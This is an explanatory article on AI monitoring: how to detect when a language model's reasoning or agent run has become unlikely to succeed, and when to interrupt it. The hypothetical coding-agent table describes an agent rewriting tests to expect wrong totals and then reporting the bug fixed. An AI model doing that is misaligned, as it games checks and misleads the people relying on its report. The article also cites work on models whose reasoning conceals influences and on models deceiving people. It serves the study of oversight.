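# Detecting points of no return in AI reasoning and timing an interruption

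## How language models reason, act and are interrupted

A language model is a computer program that generates text. People now use them to work through long problems and operate software, often with little supervision. An attempt at a task can go wrong early and still run for minutes or hours. The model sometimes repairs the mistake in later steps, but otherwise the attempt passes a point of no return, a step after which it will probably fail unless something outside the model changes its course. Researchers have begun to look for signs of that step in what models write and do and in the numbers inside them, hoping that a person or a program could interrupt at the right moment. Most of the direct evidence dates from 2026 and comes from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and inspect.

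### One token at a time

Almost every language model in wide use is autoregressive: it generates text in order, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The model takes everything written so far, computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product, as *Can You Detect the Difference?* (2025) sets out:

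P(x₁, …, x_N) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(x_N | x₁, …, x_{N−1})

The probability of each token depends on all the tokens before it, and the model never deletes a token while generating. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) calls each chosen token "irrevocably appended" and treats this as the main structural weakness of such models, because a small early mistake changes the probabilities of everything that follows. The tokens do remain, but the model can still correct the error, so the paper's claim is too strong. A model that has written "17 × 6 = 112" cannot remove the line, but it can write "wait, that should be 102" and continue from the corrected figure, with both lines still in its context. How often models make such corrections is an empirical question.

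A few designs let a model erase text it has already written. Diffusion language models start from a fully masked text and fill in all positions over several passes, so a later pass can mask and replace a doubtful token. In practice, the standard versions do not reliably correct their own errors. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) traces this to training that scores only the masked positions, which gives the model no direct signal about whether a visible token is right. *Reviser* (2026) describes an experimental model that can delete what it has typed, but all but 15 of its 68,526 deletions removed the token typed immediately before, which fixes wording but not a bad premise several paragraphs earlier.

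### Reasoning and acting

In chain-of-thought reasoning, a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Each token depends on the earlier ones, so the steps already written affect those that follow. Current reasoning models write these steps in a separate section before the reply, and may use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens for them, according to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*. Anthropic's *Thinking*, which documents the same feature in Claude models, describes the model trying approaches, checking intermediate results and abandoning approaches that do not work.

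One of Anthropic's examples is finding the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. Dividing 1071 by 462 leaves a remainder of 147, dividing 462 by 147 leaves 21, and 21 divides 147 exactly, so the answer is 21. Each line of the reasoning uses the remainder from the line above. If the first remainder had been miscalculated as 137, correct arithmetic from there on would have given 1. Checking that the answer divides both numbers would not have caught the error, because 1 divides every whole number.

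An agent is a model with tools: it can run commands, edit files or click through websites. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) describes the core of OpenAI's coding agent as a loop that takes a user's input and has the model generate either tool calls or a reply. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, write the same loop formally. At step t the agent produces some reasoning r_t and an action a_t, and the environment returns an observation o_t, such as a screenshot or an error message. The history up to step t is

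τ_≤t = (o₀, r₁, a₁, o₁, …, r_t, a_t, o_t)

and the model draws its next action from a distribution that depends on the goal and on this whole history. One complete attempt at a task, with its reasoning, actions and results, is a run; everything in it up to a given step is a prefix. A prefix constrains an agent's next action much as earlier tokens constrain the next token.

An agent differs in that it gets feedback from its environment. In one web run from Duan and colleagues' dataset, an agent using Delta's website needed the departure field but selected the browser's address bar at step 3 and typed "SEA" there at step 4. It recognised the problem at step 5, and by step 8 it had reopened the Delta site and resumed the query. A monitor that halted the run at step 4 would have gained nothing, despite being correct about the error. Acting in an environment also makes some mistakes more serious,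 since an agent may take an action that nobody can undo, such as sending an email.

### What a monitor can see

A monitor is a program or a person that watches a run and can raise an alarm. The simplest evidence it can use is text, which includes the answer, the reasoning, the tool calls and their results. Token probabilities add a measure of how strongly the model favored each token it chose, such as 99% or 30%. A monitor can also use activations, the numbers that the model computes internally to produce each token. Each layer has thousands of them. Among the models examined in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026), a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters has 3,584 per layer and a Llama model with 70 billion has 8,192.

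Someone who runs an open-weight model can record all of this, but an outside user of a closed model gets much less. Anthropic returns either an empty field or a summary of the reasoning written by a different model. No setting returns the raw text. OpenAI also offers an optional summary instead of the raw reasoning tokens. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to drop requests for token probabilities when reasoning is on, and reasoning cannot be turned off on two of the models it covers, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. Activations stay on the provider's servers. An outside monitor must therefore work mostly from answers, tool calls, tool results and perhaps a summary.

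Without the reasoning text, a monitor can miss what influenced an answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined cases in which a misleading hint had influenced an open-weight model's answer. Among the cases where the reasoning acknowledged the hint, a monitor reading only the final answer would have missed 55.4%. Reading the reasoning as well would still not catch every case, because in 11.8% of all the influenced cases neither the reasoning nor the answer mentioned the hint. Those cases are the main argument for reading activations.

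Providers can monitor their models more closely than customers can. OpenAI monitors GPT-6 Astra for misaligned behaviour asynchronously, so the model keeps working while the check runs. OpenAI also says that misuse classifiers for its GPT-5.6 models may pause the output for several seconds while they review it. This pause lets the review finish before more text appears.

### Ways to interrupt a run

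An autoregressive model cannot delete its own text, but the program around it can. That makes some interruptions possible that no amount of self-correction could match. The main forms are these:

- Halt: the monitor stops the run, and nothing further happens until someone decides what to do.
- Ask a person: the run pauses while a human approves, corrects or redirects the next step.
- Add a warning: the run continues, with a message in the model's context that it is probably going wrong.
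- Roll back one step: the program undoes the latest action, restores the environment and lets the agent try again.
- Cut back and resample: the program discards everything after some earlier step and has the model generate a fresh continuation from there.
- Restart: the program throws the whole run away and begins again from the original request.

*The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) tested the warning and the one-step rollback, as the two interventions a practitioner would most naturally try first. A warning leaves the mistake in the context and adds a comment on it, while a one-step rollback removes the latest action but keeps any earlier faulty reasoning. Cutting back further removes more of the fault, along with any good work that followed it, and a restart keeps nothing. Closed models also limit these options. Anthropic requires developers to return reasoning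 blocks complete and unmodified with a tool's result, so an outside program can cut a run between tool calls but cannot trim a line of reasoning halfway through.

People routinely interrupt agents. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), newer users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, interrupted it in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it stops. Experienced users also let the agent act without approval more often, so they seem to watch its work and intervene when needed instead of approving each step. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, hanging or excessive. These percentages are rough because Claude classified the reasons.

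An interruption works only if the model takes it into account. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested agents built on six models by having simulated users add to, revise or retract their requests partway through web tasks. The agents often kept relying on outdated assumptions or gave answers that didn't fit the updated goal.

### Scoring a detector

A monitor usually turns a model's activations, which are thousands of numbers, into a score with a probe, a small classifier that reads one property from them. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes a simple probe that separates prompts resembling a test of the model from prompts resembling ordinary use. The researchers recorded activations on both kinds of prompt, averaged each group, and took the difference between the averages as a direction. A new prompt's score is how far its activations point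 along that direction. They repeated this for six datasets at each of the model's 80 layers, which gave 480 probes, and kept the best one per dataset. They also compared the probes with classifiers that used only prompt length or special tokens. This check was necessary because a probe can score well by detecting something trivial. The same method can produce a probe for failing runs, using prefixes of runs that later failed as one group and prefixes of runs that succeeded as the other.

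Researchers usually report the quality of such a score as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the detector scores a random failing run above a random succeeding one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. AUROC measures how well the score ranks runs, but an alarm also needs a threshold, and once that is set, recall, the false-positive rate and precision matter more. Recall is the share of failing runs that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of succeeding runs that it flags. Precision is the share of its alarms that are correct, which depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all runs that fail.

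*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) reports a monitor that combined activations with outwardly observable signals and reached an AUROC of 0.957 on one test set. With the threshold set to hold false positives to 5%, its recall was only 64%. If 50 of 1,000 runs fail, a monitor with those rates flags 32 of the failing runs and about 48 of the 950 good ones, so its precision is 40%. If only 10 of the 1,000 fail, it catches about 6 and still flags about 50 good runs. Precision falls to roughly 11%, which means nearly nine in ten alarms interrupt a run that was going to succeed. Naagarajan and Streif likewise report that precision stays low when failures are rare, and they conclude that such a monitor should rank runs for review, not replace the review.

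AUROC also doesn't measure how early an alarm comes. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) compared alarms for responses that get stuck in a repetition loop. One rule flagged any response that hit the length limit. It had the highest AUROC on two of the models, Llama and Mistral, although it could flag a response only at the last token, after the loop had used up all the tokens allowed.

### A run that goes wrong

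Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a shop's software, which reports wrong daily totals for orders placed near midnight. The cause is a time-zone conversion.

| Step | What the agent does | What a monitor could do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Runs the tests and sees one fail | Nothing yet |
| 2 | Reasons that a rounding function is to blame | A probe might show doubt; the text looks plausible |
| 3 | Edits the rounding function; the test still fails | Add a warning that the result contradicts the diagnosis |
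| 4 | Edits the same function again; two more tests fail | Cut back to step 1 and resample |
| 5 | Changes the tests to expect the wrong totals | Ask a person before the edit goes through |
| 6 | Sees every test pass and reports the bug fixed | Reject the result, if it kept a copy of the original tests |

The error starts at step 2, but an alarm there would be premature in many runs. Wrong first guesses are normal in debugging, and the model often corrects them after a test fails, as one does at step 3. By step 4 the evidence of an error is stronger, and the repair is larger because undoing only the latest edit would leave the false diagnosis in the context. A simple rule about test files can easily catch step 5, but after step 6 the transcript looks like a successful run.

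Real runs are harder to mark. In *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing*, Modgil (2026) had three annotators read a 56-action run in which Claude worked on a bug in astropy, an astronomy library. Using the same written rubric, they labelled each action at which someone should make the agent pause, reflect or clarify. They flagged 8, 6 and 15 actions, and no action appeared on all three lists. Their agreement was barely above chance. With only one run and three annotators, the exact level of agreement means little. The agent eventually fixed the bug, so it is unclear whether it needed any of the suggested interruptions.

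Predicting failure more accurately would not by itself show that interruption helps. Vasudev and colleagues built a critic, a small model that predicts from the steps so far whether a run will fail. Its AUROC was 0.94, but when its alarms triggered interruptions, one agent's success rate fell by 26 percentage points. It is therefore a separate question whether a monitor can recognise a point of no return in time, and whether interrupting the run then helps.

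## What counts as a point of no return

A transcript records the one way a run went. Whether the run was already lost at some step depends on the other ways it could have gone from there, and the transcript does not contain those. The quantity that captures them is the success probability:

V(k) = the chance that a run ends acceptably if the same model continues from the prefix ending at step k, without help and with the budget that remains

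V(0) is the model's ordinary success rate on the task. After the last step the outcome is fixed, so V is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed. The point of no return at level e is the first step from which V stays below e until the end of the run. At e = 0.05, fewer than one in twenty continuations would still succeed, but someone might choose a much higher level if restarting takes little compute.

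Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, measured V for coding agents. Their main agent used Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model, to fix real bugs from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, which includes tests for checking each fix. They took 47 failed runs, restored the agent's state at many steps of each, and let it continue many times from each step. They set e at 0.15 and required an upper confidence bound on V, not only the estimate, to stay at or below e. In one run, on the plotting library matplotlib, the agent made a routine file search at step 6 and turned to the wrong class. Nine of 32 continuations from just before the search fixed the bug, but none of the 32 from just after it did. Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, apply the same quantity to written reasoning and call it the "potential".

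### Relative to a model, a budget and help

One model can have almost no chance of success from a prefix that another model could easily complete. Bachmann and colleagues gave a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, the opening part of a larger model's reasoning on problems from AIME, a US mathematics competition. With as little as 20% of that reasoning, the small model began to solve problems it had previously failed. V therefore depends on both the prefix and the model that continues it. If a stronger model takes over a run, any point of no return measured with the weaker one no longer applies.

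Some runs that look lost have only run short of steps. Shen and colleagues allowed 100 steps per run, so a continuation from step 60 had 40 left, and 31% of all continuations failed by running out. They repeated the measurement on ten runs with the full 100 steps restored. The largest drop in V stayed within three steps of its old position in six runs and moved later in the other four. A weaker agent, built on Qwen3.5-9B, ran out of steps in 58% of its continuations, and restoring its budget moved the drop later in all ten runs tested.

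Some researchers avoid V and ask only whether any continuation succeeds. *Deep Dense Exploration for LLM Reinforcement Learning via Pivot-Driven Resampling* (2026), a paper on training models, labels a position in a failed run recoverable if at least one of eight continuations reaches the right answer. This label depends on the number of tries. From a prefix with V = 0.05, the chance that at least one continuation succeeds is 34% with eight tries and 92% with 50, so the same prefix would probably be labeled unrecoverable in the first case and recoverable in the second. By contrast, extra samples make an estimate of V more precise without changing what it estimates.

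V also leaves out outside help, such as deleting the faulty part of the reasoning. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought*, studied failed reasoning from GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model. When they cut the text just before the first wrong commitment, 17.5% of continuations reached the right answer. When they kept that commitment and continued from a later passage in which the model was checking its work, 6.7% did. After a point of no return, the model can no longer be expected to succeed alone, but an interruption may still work, even much later.

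### Four states that look alike

A run can be settled, wrong, or unlikely to correct itself, or it can have irreversible effects on the world. Each of these conditions can occur without the others, though people often treat them as one.

A run is settled when its answer will no longer change. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio et al., 2026) deliberately measures this whether or not the answer is correct. Suppose a model finds that the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 is 21 and then rechecks the division twice. The run is settled, but its answer is correct and V is close to 1.

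A run can be wrong, meaning that its prefix contains an error, before its answer has settled. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first counted four binary digits for each of the five base-16 digits, which gives 20. But the leading 6 is 110 in binary, which has only three digits, so the answer is 19. The model later converted the number to decimal, got 19, noticed the conflict and worked out where the 20 had come from.

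A run is unlikely to correct itself when V is low, but V can be low even if the model has made no error. For example, an agent may have read the right files and drawn the right conclusions, but have only two steps left to write and test a long fix. It has said nothing false, given no answer and changed nothing, so there is nothing to correct. This is why the definition of V counts successes instead of corrections. V can even be low before the model writes anything, if the task is too hard for it.

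An action is irreversible when nobody can practically undo its effects. An agent that sends a requested email to the right person has done something irreversible, even though the run is going well. A wrong answer to a mathematics problem is reversible even though V is 0, because the user can throw the answer away. A low V therefore doesn't show by itself whether retrying is safe. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) bases the choice of recovery on the failure and its possible effects, so a reversible error may permit a retry.

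### Resampling and forced answers

Researchers estimate V by resampling, which means generating many continuations from a fixed prefix and counting the successes. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to single tokens. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, wrote one answer to a question. At each token of that answer, the researchers substituted every alternative to which the model gave a probability of at least 5%, up to ten, and generated 30 continuations from each. A forking token is one where such a swap leads to a very different outcome.

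One question that Bigelow and colleagues tested depended on identifying an American actress born on 19 June 1972. For the first 33 tokens, the most common final answer across continuations was Robin Tunney, which was correct. At token 34 the model wrote the name of Mia Sara, an actress born on the same day in 1967, and the continuations switched abruptly to that answer. The model's confidence in its leading answer was about 40% at the first token and almost 100% at the last, so someone who read only the end of the text would have missed the earlier uncertainty. Other abrupt changes came at tokens as ordinary as an opening bracket. The researchers found at least one abrupt change in 63% of answers to a letter-joining puzzle, in 27% to 43% of answers on four sets of mathematics and knowledge questions, and in none on a coin-flip task. The method used about a million tokens per answer, so they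 tested only 30 questions per task.

Bogdan and colleagues measured the importance of whole sentences rather than tokens. They used R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, an open-weight reasoning model, on ten mathematics problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and generated 100 continuations at each sentence. They then compared the final answers the model reached with the sentence in place to those it reached when it wrote something with a different meaning instead. They call sentences with an unusually large effect thought anchors. These were typically sentences that set out a plan or backtracked. Calculations mattered less because the plan usually led to the same calculation.

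Forking tokens and thought anchors are both places where the range of likely endings changes, and the change can be towards the right answer. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) reports that when a chain of thought is cut partway and the rest is regenerated, the original answer comes back more often if it was correct. Many runs that end in a wrong answer must therefore still be able to reach a different one at the point of the cut.

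Agents are harder to resample because the program has to restore their files and the rest of their environment along with the text. Shen and colleagues re-executed every recorded command in a fresh container, an isolated copy of the software environment, and dropped any run whose results did not match the original. They reconstructed 74% of the runs they tried. This method cannot replay an agent that has already sent messages or placed orders, so the best measurements of V come from tasks where actions are easy to undo.

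A method that takes less compute is the forced answer, which cuts the reasoning off and makes the model answer at once. This measures what answer the model can extract from the text so far, which may differ greatly from the answer it would reach if it kept reasoning. In the binary-digits example, the thirteenth sentence began the conversion to decimal. Resampling showed a steep rise in accuracy there, since most continuations would now complete the conversion and get 19. Forced answers did not show this rise, because the model had not yet done the calculation.

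*Reasoning that Travels* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on identical prefixes, but gave one model's reasoning to a different, weaker model. On AIME problems, when the weaker model had to answer immediately, 94.5% of its first correct answers came only after the correct answer had appeared in the text. When it could keep reasoning, 88% of its first correct answers came before that point. Low accuracy under forced answers therefore doesn't show that a run is lost, and the method is better suited to finding when an answer has settled.

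### One trace, several answers

Suppose a small model must count the ways six people can sit at a round table if two of them refuse to sit together. Seatings that differ only by a rotation count as the same. There are 5! = 120 seatings. The two sit together in 48 of them, so the answer is 72. The table shows an invented trace with its true values of V.

| Step | What the model writes | V | Change |
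|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plans to count all seatings and subtract those with the two together | 0.70 | |
| 2 | Remarks that six people form 12 pairs (they form 15), but never uses the figure | 0.68 | −0.02 |
| 3 | Counts the seats as if they were in a row: 6! = 720 | 0.35 | −0.33 |
| 4 | Counts the seatings with the two together: 2 × 5! = 240 | 0.33 | −0.02 |
| 5 | Subtracts: 720 − 240 = 480 | 0.30 | −0.03 |
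| 6 | Rechecks the subtraction but not the row | 0.12 | −0.18 |
| 7 | Recalculates 6! and gets 720 again | 0.10 | −0.02 |
| 8 | Asserts that every rotation is a new seating | 0.04 | −0.06 |
| 9 | Summarises the calculation | 0.03 | −0.01 |
| 10 | Prepares to answer 480 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

A rule that requires a drop of more than 0.3 picks step 3. A rule that requires the value to stay below 0.05 picks step 8, or step 6 with the threshold of 0.15 that Shen and colleagues chose. A reader looking for the first mistake may well pick step 2, since the remark about pairs is false, although it barely lowers the chance of success. For someone deciding when to interrupt, the difference between steps 3 and 8 matters most. Stopping at step 3 saves more work, but 35% of the stopped runs would have succeeded, compared with 4% at step 8.

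Labels for the first mistake also do badly in practice. Shen and colleagues had four OpenAI models read the transcripts and mark the earliest error. 66% of the marked steps showed no drop in V, and only 7 of 188 answers named the step with the largest drop. Of the models' 162 labels, 43 fell after the certified point of no return. A human annotator did little better, with no drop in V at five of the ten labels tested. Many of these measurements used only 16 continuations on each side of the label, which is too few to rule out a small drop at any one step. The result is therefore more reliable for the labels as a group than for any single label.

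*Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combined the two approaches. Gemini 3 Pro marked where the reasoning of a 1.5-billion-parameter model first became invalid, and over 85% of these errors came in the first 30% of the trace. The researchers then resampled from just before the error. In more than 20% of failed runs, at least one continuation reached the right answer. This shows that the model could have avoided the error in those runs, but not that it could have recovered after making it. In the remaining runs, no continuation succeeded even with the error removed, which suggests that V was often low before the marked error.

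All these comparisons depend on how precisely anyone can measure V. With n continuations the standard error of the estimate is

√(V(1 − V) / n)

For 50 continuations and V = 0.5, the standard error is about 0.07, so an estimate of 0.50 is compatible with true values from roughly 0.36 to 0.64. The difference between two estimates has a larger standard error, about 0.09 for the drop at step 3, so that drop of 0.33 stands out clearly. In *The Point of No Return*, Merrill and Srivastava (2026) look for sudden changes in the chance that a model deceives someone. They also use 50 continuations, with a threshold of 0.3, which is about three standard errors in the worst case. Even so, checking every sentence of a long trace would sometimes produce a false drop. If V stayed at 0.5 through 144 sentences, the average length of Bogdan and colleagues' traces, the chance of at least one false drop that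 large would be about one in eight.

Confirming that V is low takes many continuations. A prefix with V = 0.058 would still produce 50 failures in a row 5% of the time, because 0.942⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05. Zero successes in 50 therefore allow V up to about 0.06 at the usual 95% confidence, and establishing a level of 0.05 takes 59 failures in a row. At step 8 of the table, where V is 0.04, a researcher with 50 continuations would typically see two successes and could only conclude that V is below about 0.12. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) plots failures of Qwen3-4B on AIME 2026 in which V is high at early prefixes, then drops sharply and stays down. The pattern is clear, but each prefix had only 16 continuations, and 16 failures are still consistent with a V of 0.17.

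Shen and colleagues used an average of 331 continuations per run, but simulated repetitions of their procedure found the exact step of the largest drop only 28% of the time and came within three steps 47% of the time. They consider the certified point of no return more robust. It requires only that V be low and stay low, whereas the step identified as the largest drop can change whenever two drops are similar in size.

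### Why a low V rarely climbs back

V(k) is the chance of success from step k, so it equals the average of V(k+1) over all the next steps the model might take, weighted by their probabilities. At step 7 in the table, for example, V is 0.10. If the model goes on to argue for its assumption nine times in ten, and V then falls to 0.04, V must average 0.64 in the remaining cases, since 0.9 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.64 = 0.10. V might rise that far if the model returns to the fact that the table in the problem is round.

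Mathematicians call such a sequence a martingale. *Martingale Foresight Sampling* (2026), which applies the idea to choosing reasoning steps, compares it to a fair game in which a player's expected holdings after the next round equal their current holdings. V therefore does not fall on average across all the ways a run might go.

A run seldom recovers from a very low V. Let q be the chance that a run now at V = 0.05 ever gets back to 0.5. By the definition of V, runs that get there succeed at least half the time, so the chance that the run recovers and then succeeds is at least q × 0.5. This cannot exceed the run's total chance of success, which is 0.05, so q is at most 10%. In general, the chance of ever climbing from v to a higher level c is at most v/c. This is a case of Ville's inequality, which *Just on Time* (2026) uses to decide when a diffusion language model can safely fix a token.

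The bound is much weaker for small climbs. From 0.04, the chance of touching 0.05 again can be as high as 80%. A monitor at step 8 therefore cannot establish that V will stay below 0.05, because that depends on the rest of the run. A decision requires only the run's current chance of success, which is 4% if the monitor's estimate is good.

A run can also recover from a single sharp drop. If V falls from 0.70 to 0.35, the chance that it returns to 0.70 may be as high as 50%. In a trace that Bachmann and colleagues examined, Qwen2.5-7B tried an inequality that did not give a tight enough bound, and V dropped steeply. The model then identified a symmetry in the problem, V rose again, and the answer was correct.

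The bound holds for the true V under the model's own sampling. A noisy estimate can cross a level that V has not crossed. If someone adds a hint, changes the sampling settings or switches to another model, V's expected later value no longer has to equal its current value. A good interruption is one that raises that expected value.

### The problem with studying only failures

V is 0 at the end of every failed run, so each one has a point of no return at any level above zero, at its last step if not earlier. Shen and colleagues found a certified point of no return in all 47 of their failed runs, but this result was almost guaranteed, so it is not evidence that agents get stuck.

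A game of chance has the same property. Suppose a player wins if most of 11 coin tosses come up heads. In every lost game, the chance of winning falls from 0.5 to 0, often with a steep drop near the end, and stays at 0 from the sixth tail on, even though the player made no mistake. The average over lost games also falls from the start. Bachmann and colleagues prove that, among language model runs that end correctly, V rises or stays level on average from each step to the next. Since the average over all runs stays flat, the average over failed runs cannot rise. A curve drawn from failed runs alone would therefore fall whether or not the model made an identifiable mistake.

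The open questions are how early the point comes, how abruptly V falls and whether anything visible marks the fall. The measurements of Shen and colleagues are informative on all three:

- **How early:** The largest drop came at a median of 28% of the way through the run, and the certified point of no return a median of six steps later. In 35 of the 47 runs the largest drop came no later than the agent's first edit, while it was still exploring the code.
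- **How abrupt:** In 17 runs a single drop accounted for at least half of the total loss. In the other 30 the loss was more spread out. The invented trace above would just fall in the larger group, since step 3 accounts for 0.33 of the 0.70 lost after step 1, or 47%.
- **How visible:** At 81% of the largest drops the agent was only reading something. But 75% of all its steps were reads, so the type of action is almost no use as a warning.

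These figures describe only failures on tasks that the agent could sometimes do. Shen and colleagues drew their runs from the 21 of 150 tasks that the agent solved in two to six of eight attempts. The agent failed all eight attempts on another 28 tasks, which account for well over half of its roughly 380 failed runs. In many of those runs, V was probably low from the beginning, with no later step at which the agent lost its chance, although eight failures don't prove that a task is impossible.

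Judges that look for mistakes in failed runs also need to be tested on successful ones. The two newest judges in the same experiment, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, marked a mistake in nearly every failed run, but they also marked a mistake in eight of the ten successful runs. Merrill and Srivastava avoid this problem by keeping one honest and one deceptive trace from each starting situation. Sharp drops in V need the same check, because they also occur in traces that end in correct answers. Among correct answers to AIME problems that a model did not always solve, Bachmann and colleagues found a sharp drop in 5% to 41% of traces, depending on the model.

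## Whether errors compound over a long task

If a model has a small chance of making a fatal mistake at every step, its chance of finishing shrinks towards zero as tasks get longer. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, made the best-known version of this argument in a debate in March 2023. Let e be the probability that a newly generated token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

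P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

which falls exponentially with n. In a post that the Japanese notes page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* reproduces, LeCun added that training can make e smaller but cannot eliminate the problem, and that a solution would need models that are not autoregressive.

The formula assumes a constant error rate, independent errors, and no recovery from any error. One of LeCun's slides, quoted in PPC Land's *lecun calls auto regressive llms doomed at nyu seminar*, includes the condition "assuming independence of errors". Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, notes that LeCun called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but treats both independence and the lack of recovery as empirical questions.

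The argument looks stronger than it is if one switches between two meanings of e. In the strict sense, e is the chance that a token rules out every correct answer. Such an error is irreversible by definition, but e may be close to zero, because the model can still write a correction after almost any token before the end of a text. In the looser sense, e is the chance of an ordinary mistake. That chance may be large enough to worry about, but (1 − e)ⁿ is then the chance of a text with no mistakes, and a text can contain mistakes and still reach a correct answer.

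A constant error rate per token is also implausible. In resampling experiments by Bigelow and colleagues, the likely answer often changed abruptly at a single token, so an average over all tokens describes few of them well. It makes more sense to count steps, such as a line of reasoning or an agent's action, and to ask what happens after a mistake.

### Adding recovery

Suppose a run can be on track, in error but recoverable, or lost. At each step, an on-track run makes an error with probability e. While an error remains open, the model corrects it with probability c per step, and it becomes permanent with probability d. A lost run stays lost. Every open error eventually ends one way or the other if the run continues, and the share that ends in loss is

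f = d / (c + d)

With c at 20% and d at 5%, f is 0.05 / 0.25, so one error in five is fatal. An error stays open for only four steps on average, so over a long run the chance of survival is approximately

P(survive) ≈ (1 − e × f)ⁿ

If each step has a 1% chance of error and no error can be recovered from, about 13% of runs survive 200 steps, since 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13. If recovery lowers the rate of lasting errors to 0.2% per step, about 67% survive, since 0.998²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.67. By an exact calculation, 66% of runs are on track at step 200 and another 3% have an error that is not yet resolved.

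| Case | Error rate (e) | Corrected per step (c) | Made permanent per step (d) | Share fatal (f) | Survive 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery | 1% | none | at once | all | 13% |
| Recovery | 1% | 20% | 5% | 1 in 5 | 67% |
| Half as many errors | 0.5% | 20% | 5% | 1 in 5 | 82% |
| Corrections twice as fast | 1% | 40% | 5% | 1 in 9 | 80% |
| Errors mostly stick | 1% | 5% | 20% | 4 in 5 | 20% |

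The outcome depends on e × f, the error rate times the share of errors that the model never corrects. In this example, halving the number of errors helps about as much as doubling the speed of correction. The rates are illustrative, and real ones depend on how often an agent repairs its own mistakes and how readily a reasoning model backtracks.

In the model, an error is also distinct from a point of no return. When many steps remain, a run's probability of success, V, is about 80% as high just after an error as it was on track. V falls to zero only when the run enters the lost state.

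With recovery, the share of surviving runs still falls exponentially, but more slowly. The number of steps that half of all runs survive rises from 69 to about 346, but only 2% of runs survive 2,000 steps. LeCun's conclusion therefore still holds for long enough tasks, unless the rate of fatal errors falls as a task goes on. The length required depends on e × f, the rate of fatal errors per step, and the argument gives no value for it.

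### Errors that lead to more errors

One error by a language model can lead to more. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) built three sets of questions on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often stated a wrong answer and then defended it with at least one more false claim. When they tested the models on these claims separately, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 recognised 87%. The models could therefore recognise many of the claims as false, but made them anyway because they fit what the models had already written. Zhang and colleagues call this hallucination snowballing. The pattern also appears in newer models.

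*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) measured whether errors compound from one claim to the next in Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. A claim was more likely to be unsupported when the previous one was, by a factor that rose with model size from 1.28 to 2.85. Part of this effect reflects ignorance, since a model that knows little about a topic will get most of it wrong. Among responses with both supported and unsupported claims, the factor was smaller, rising from 1.08 to 1.71.

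Clustered errors can make the formula too pessimistic about how many runs contain no error. Suppose 1% of all steps contain an error, and errors come in bursts of four. A new burst then starts at only one step in 400, so 61% of 200-step runs contain no error, compared with 13% if the errors were independent. Clustering does harm after the first error, because a model that generates justifications for its mistake is less likely to correct it, which moves the run towards the last row of the table.

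In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether earlier errors cause later ones. They gave models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. Each turn, the model looked up the number for a given word and added it to a running total, a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. A constant accuracy of 99% would have kept that chance above 50% for 68 turns. Qwen3-32B's accuracy per turn must therefore have averaged below 96%, so it had dropped well below its first-turn level.

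A longer context could explain that drop, so the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones and varied how many were wrong. When the whole history was correct, very large models without a reasoning phase, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2, were still almost perfect at turn 100. Their accuracy fell as the number of wrong answers in the history rose. The score counted a turn as correct if the model added properly to whatever total it had, so inheriting a wrong total does not explain the decline. Sinha and colleagues call the effect self-conditioning. It probably occurs because models learn to continue a text plausibly, and more errors are a plausible continuation of a text full of errors. Larger models were no less prone to it. The researchers also found it in agents on more realistic tasks, including a simulated online shop.

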